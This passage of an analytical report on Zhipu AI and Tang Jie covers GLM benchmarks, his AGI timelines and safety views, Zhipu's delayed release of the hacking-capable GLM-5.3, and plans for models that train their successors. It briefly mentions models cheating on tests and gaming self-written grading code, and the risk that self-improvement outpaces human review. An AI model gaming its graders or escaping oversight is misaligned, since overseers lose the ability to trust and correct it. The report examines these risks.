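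He could point to a new model, GLM-5.2, which had just come second to Fable 5 in Code Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, called it the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on an index that combines several tests. GLM-5.1, which is the same size, scored 40, and the best open models from other companies scored 44. On a set of long work tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1, so some of the improvement probably came from letting the model work for longer.

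The overall gap in scores was closing too. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, named Z.ai among the companies behind China's rapid progress. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg's analysts found.

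Judging by scores, the gap between public models had clearly stopped widening by the summer, even if it was widening when Tang gave his warning in January. His argument about unreleased models could still be right, because none of these rankings can include them. The percentages also don't measure how long catching up would take. A 3% shortfall could take a month or a year to close, and the American companies would be releasing new models in the meantime.

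Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives it 60 points on a slightly revised version of the same index, eighth among 181 models in its price class. The evaluator also lists the model, Zhipu's strongest at the time, as proprietary, seven months after Tang had mocked Chinese developers for consoling themselves with open models.

Tang had been pairing GLM-4V with OpenAI's GPT-4V since 2023, so his list had long put the two companies level on vision. But Zhipu's main model lacked vision until November, and GLM-5.3 took only text as input. *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a round-up of that month's AI news by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the new GLM-5.4 can understand images. It also reports that the model extended Zhipu's coding tools to video production and mechanical design, but gives no independent score for it.

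## What Tang said about general intelligence, its timing and its risks

In 2023 Tang showed a plan that began with matching OpenAI and ended with AGI within ten years. In 2024 he presented forecasts of machines that would surpass people altogether, and he briefly named their safety as a research problem. He returned to the subject in 2026, when Zhipu had begun using its models to help build their successors.

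### The ten-year plan

Tang set four goals near the end of his 2023 deck on cognitive intelligence. He gave their timing as intervals, so the calendar years below assume a start in 2023.

| Deadline | Goal | What the machine learns | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (2024) | Match OpenAI | Language | Home-grown technology with ChatGPT's functions; uses in national security and ideology |
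| 3 years (2026) | Original research | Using tools | New multimodal models; trustworthy, reliable, safe and explainable output |
| 5 years (2028) | Collaboration between people and AI | Working together | Reflection and decision-making; AI that acts in the physical world |
| 10 years (2033) | AGI | Rudimentary consciousness | Emotion, creativity and the discovery of scientific laws |

The inclusion of consciousness in the list is surprising, because most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and a machine might match people at every task without experiencing anything. Tang probably meant consciousness in a functional sense. His next slide has a note from 2020 on global workspace theory, which holds that many unconscious processes run in parallel and conscious thought links the ones that a task needs. In his machine-learning version, pretrained models would be the unconscious, long-term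 memory, and a simpler model trained for a particular goal would be the conscious part. A later slide lists nine functions of consciousness, including spotting one's own errors and monitoring oneself. Engineers could test a machine for these functions, but passing the tests would not establish whether it felt anything.

GLM-4 was already using tools in January 2024, two years ahead of the plan. At Zhipu's results call on 31 August 2026, where Tang also spoke, chairman Liu Debing divided progress into chat, coding, agents, co-working and self-evolving AI. Zhipu placed itself between coding and the next steps, agents and co-working, so collaboration by 2028 looks achievable.

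Explainable output, due in 2026, is further behind. In July 2026, Tang still named the study of how models reach their decisions as a research direction.

### How soon is "soon"?

The two forecasts share a slide in the Chinese deck from 2024, under the heading "2024: year one of AGI?" The first, which Tang dated to 2019, is that AI will soon exceed people on cognitive problems that a computational model can describe. The second, dated 2023, is about problems in general. AI would teach itself (from "GPT to GPT-zero"), surpass people in every respect and become superintelligent. Tang added, with a question mark, that it might then investigate scientific laws and the origin of the world. "Zero" probably alludes to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

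Tang defined "soon" as 5 to 20 years in both cases, so the first forecast covers 2024 to 2039 and the second 2028 to 2043. The plan's date for AGI, 2033, is consistent with both forecasts, but each range spans 15 years, so many other dates would be too.

The early end of the second range fits the plan badly. Superintelligence in 2028 would arrive five years before the plan expected AGI, in the year when machines were supposed to be learning to work with people. The explanation may be that the plan was for Chinese research, which had to start by matching others, while the forecasts were about AI anywhere. An American laboratory could then fulfill Tang's forecast by building a superintelligent system in 2028, though this would make his plan obsolete.

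The plan's AGI and the forecast's superintelligence may also be nearly the same machine, since both include the ability to discover scientific laws. If so, the plan's date falls a third of the way into the forecast range, and the two agree fairly well.

Whether the 2019 forecast has come true is hard to tell. A computational model can describe chess and Go, and programs had beaten the best human players at both before 2019. If Tang meant every problem of this kind, there is no list to check the forecast against. The 2023 forecast is easier to judge because a machine that surpassed people in every respect would be hard to miss, but it can't be proved wrong before 2043. Tang gave no probabilities or reasons for either range. His work on loss thresholds doesn't supply them, since it relates abilities to training and contains no dates.

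### Three kinds of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Tang used it for three different concerns.

The most familiar risk is bad output. The plan's third-year goal of trustworthy and explainable content addresses this risk, as does a slide on search in the 2024 deck, where Tang wanted answers without hallucinations (invented facts) that users could trace to a source. These are ordinary engineering problems, because a developer can count the false answers and check the citations.

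The plan lists national security and ideology together as areas in which to use models. Tang did not present either as a danger. He might have meant using models to serve the state or making sure their answers were politically acceptable, but the slide is too brief to tell which. Both aims concern the state's interests, which a model could serve well while being unsafe in other ways.

Only the third concern is about machines that people might be unable to control. The 2024 deck's roadmap to AGI includes the task "research superalignment, and solve the safety problem of superintelligence". Below it, Tang asked how to achieve superalignment "that conforms to human values". OpenAI had popularised the term in July 2023, when it set up a team with that name. The corresponding words in the English version of the roadmap, from Tang's ICLR talk, are "Super Alignment" and "AI Security". "Security"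 is most likely a translation of *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", because the Chinese roadmap concerns the behaviour of superintelligence, not hacking.

Tang's slides contain little else on these subjects. The 2023 deck lists the "consciousness and values" of large models among its research topics, without explanation. More than 20 of the 59 slides in the 2024 Chinese deck are about generating video. The few words on the roadmap are also the only ones in the 66 ICLR slides about the risks promised in the abstract. One of ICLR's pages for the talk has a heading for a video, so he may be on record saying more, but no known transcript or press report describes it.

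### Named but not argued

A critic could fairly object that Tang named safety without arguing for it. He forecast a machine that would surpass people in every respect, possibly within five years, and his answer to the danger was to research the problem and solve it. His slides don't cover how such a machine might go wrong, how people could check work they no longer understood, or what a laboratory should do if its models improved faster than its methods of controlling them. When he discussed emergent abilities, by contrast, he showed the main objection, his group's experiments and a formula.

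Work on superalignment can be just as concrete. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a March 2025 paper by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu. The researchers asked people to judge a critique of an AI's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. People often found this easier and did it more accurately, but the AI models of the time struggled to criticise their own work in the same way. This is a particular problem for Tang's approach because "GLM-zero", the self-teaching system he described at the end of his ICLR talk, was supposed to learn partly through self-criticism.

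Much of the Chinese deck is a guide to installing and running a video model, so Tang's defenders could reasonably reply that it was a technical talk. That defense is weaker for the ICLR talk, because Tang had included the risks of AGI in his own abstract.

They could also point out that a company can take safety seriously without its chief scientist giving talks about it, and Zhipu did make safety commitments in these years.

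### What Zhipu promised and did

On 21 May 2024, twelve days after Tang's ICLR talk, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu does not appear to have published one by then or since, so outsiders can't know which risks it would refuse to accept.

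Zhipu also joined 16 other Chinese companies in making domestic AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. According to Concordia AI, the companies agreed to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and support research on the risks of advanced AI. The commitments put less emphasis than the Seoul text on deciding which risks are unacceptable, and the industry alliance behind them cannot enforce them. But a government-linked think tank asked the companies to report on their safety teams and tests by 15 March 2025.

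Zhipu's clearest action came with GLM-5.3, which it launched on 14 August 2026 while withholding the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run or modify the model, for another two weeks. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Zhipu used the time for safety tests and gave selected security partners controlled access.

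Zhipu wrote in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that this skill was emergent and had "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on hacking exercises, so only the speed can have been a surprise. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of attacking software, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, so the "proprietary" label on Artificial Analysis' page for the model applies only to its first two weeks. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) ("Zhipu opens the weights of GLM-5.3, focusing on agentic coding and cyber defence") reports one safety condition in the licence, which requires a company with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before it offers the model to others as a service. The condition covers the largest cloud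 providers but not a small group of criminals, who would probably ignore the licence anyway.

The delay gave Zhipu time to strengthen the model's safeguards and gave the security partners a head start on fixing flaws. But Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed the model once the weights were public, and users can train safeguards out of an open model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

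Open release also benefits defenders. According to Axios, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails kept American models from helping.

The delay was more than a gesture, but it was weaker than what Zhipu had promised in Seoul. A risk threshold makes release depend on test results, whereas Zhipu announced the length of the wait before the tests were finished. It also delayed only its strongest model. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) shows that Zhipu released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash immediately, while it was still withholding those of GLM-5.3.

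The company made all of these decisions, and Tang's part in them is not public. On the results call three days after the weights came out, he said that GLM models and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. He offered this as an example of coding skill carrying over to a new field, cybersecurity.

### Models that train their successors

Tang's statements about safety became more specific in 2026. In July he sent Zhipu's staff a letter announcing a "Touch High" plan, which put research on AGI ahead of short-term profit. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists four priorities from the letter: long engineering projects; teams of agents that debate and check one another's code; "fully self training", in which AI systems create new knowledge by playing against each other; and safety constraints that grow with the models' abilities. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder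 outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) adds that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as a major direction for safety research.

This went further than the 2024 decks, which mentioned safety without proposing a method for it. But Tang also wrote that "Anything short of the summit is failure", which leaves little room for stopping if the constraints don't keep up.

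In September Zhipu explained self-training to investors. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu reveals GLM-6.0 ahead of time"), the company's notice describes a loop in which the next GLM learns in environments that the current one builds. Models would produce much of their own training data, and people would spot-check it. The models would also invent practice tasks, write programs to grade those tasks, and improve the software they run on.

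Zhipu planned to spend about 60% of the HK$39.3 billion it was raising on this work, the next base model and computing infrastructure. The rest was for business expansion, acquisitions and the company's finances. Zhipu did not list safety separately, though some of the research money may pay for it.

The loop is vulnerable when a model writes both the exercise and the marking program, because a mistake in the marking can reward bad behaviour, and the next model will learn from it. Zhipu already has to guard against something similar. The company writes in its notes on testing *GLM-5.3* that it restricted internet access and removed files recording earlier versions of the code to prevent the model from cheating.

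Tang described a small working example on 17 September. GLM-5.3-Flash had to run on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips with limited memory and immature software. Within two weeks, an AI agent had helped triple the amount of work the system could handle. The agent seldom had trouble writing code, but if it knew only that the system had slowed by 20%, it could not tell which part was at fault, and a full test took hours. Tang's team therefore gave it quick ways to check whether a calculation was correct, which steps were taking the time, and which option was faster under which conditions. In one case, the agent found code that did the same calculation four times and rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast.

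"We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists", Tang wrote. 凤凰网, the news site of the broadcaster Phoenix, put only the second half of that sentence in its headline, *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI"). The article itself includes the first half, along with Tang's explanation that people still set the goals, build the tests and review every high-risk change.

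Even "smallest loop" may be an overstatement. According to the business newspaper Yicai's report of Tang's post, an agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work, so one model may have improved the system that serves a smaller model in the same family. Faster service also doesn't make a model more intelligent. The loop would close if, as Tang proposed, each finished task became a training exercise for later models.

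ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* contrasts the Chinese view of self-improvement with Silicon Valley's idea of a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software. Tang's post, which describes slow engineering and human reviewers, fits the Chinese view. It is also relevant to his 2023 forecast that self-learning would be the route to superintelligence. If Zhipu was "still far" from a self-improving model in September 2026, it is unlikely to have a superintelligent one in 2028, though another company might.

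Press reports of Tang's statements have often left out risk. Deep News' *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie* presented his January 2026 keynote as a story about rising scores on a very hard exam. Yicai's short report of the September post omits the human review. However, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang considered recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and thought it would create new risks for human oversight.

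This warning is more specific than anything on his slides from 2023 and 2024. It also applies to the safeguard he had described in September, because engineers can review every high-risk change only if they can recognise which changes are risky, and that becomes harder as the models write more of the code.
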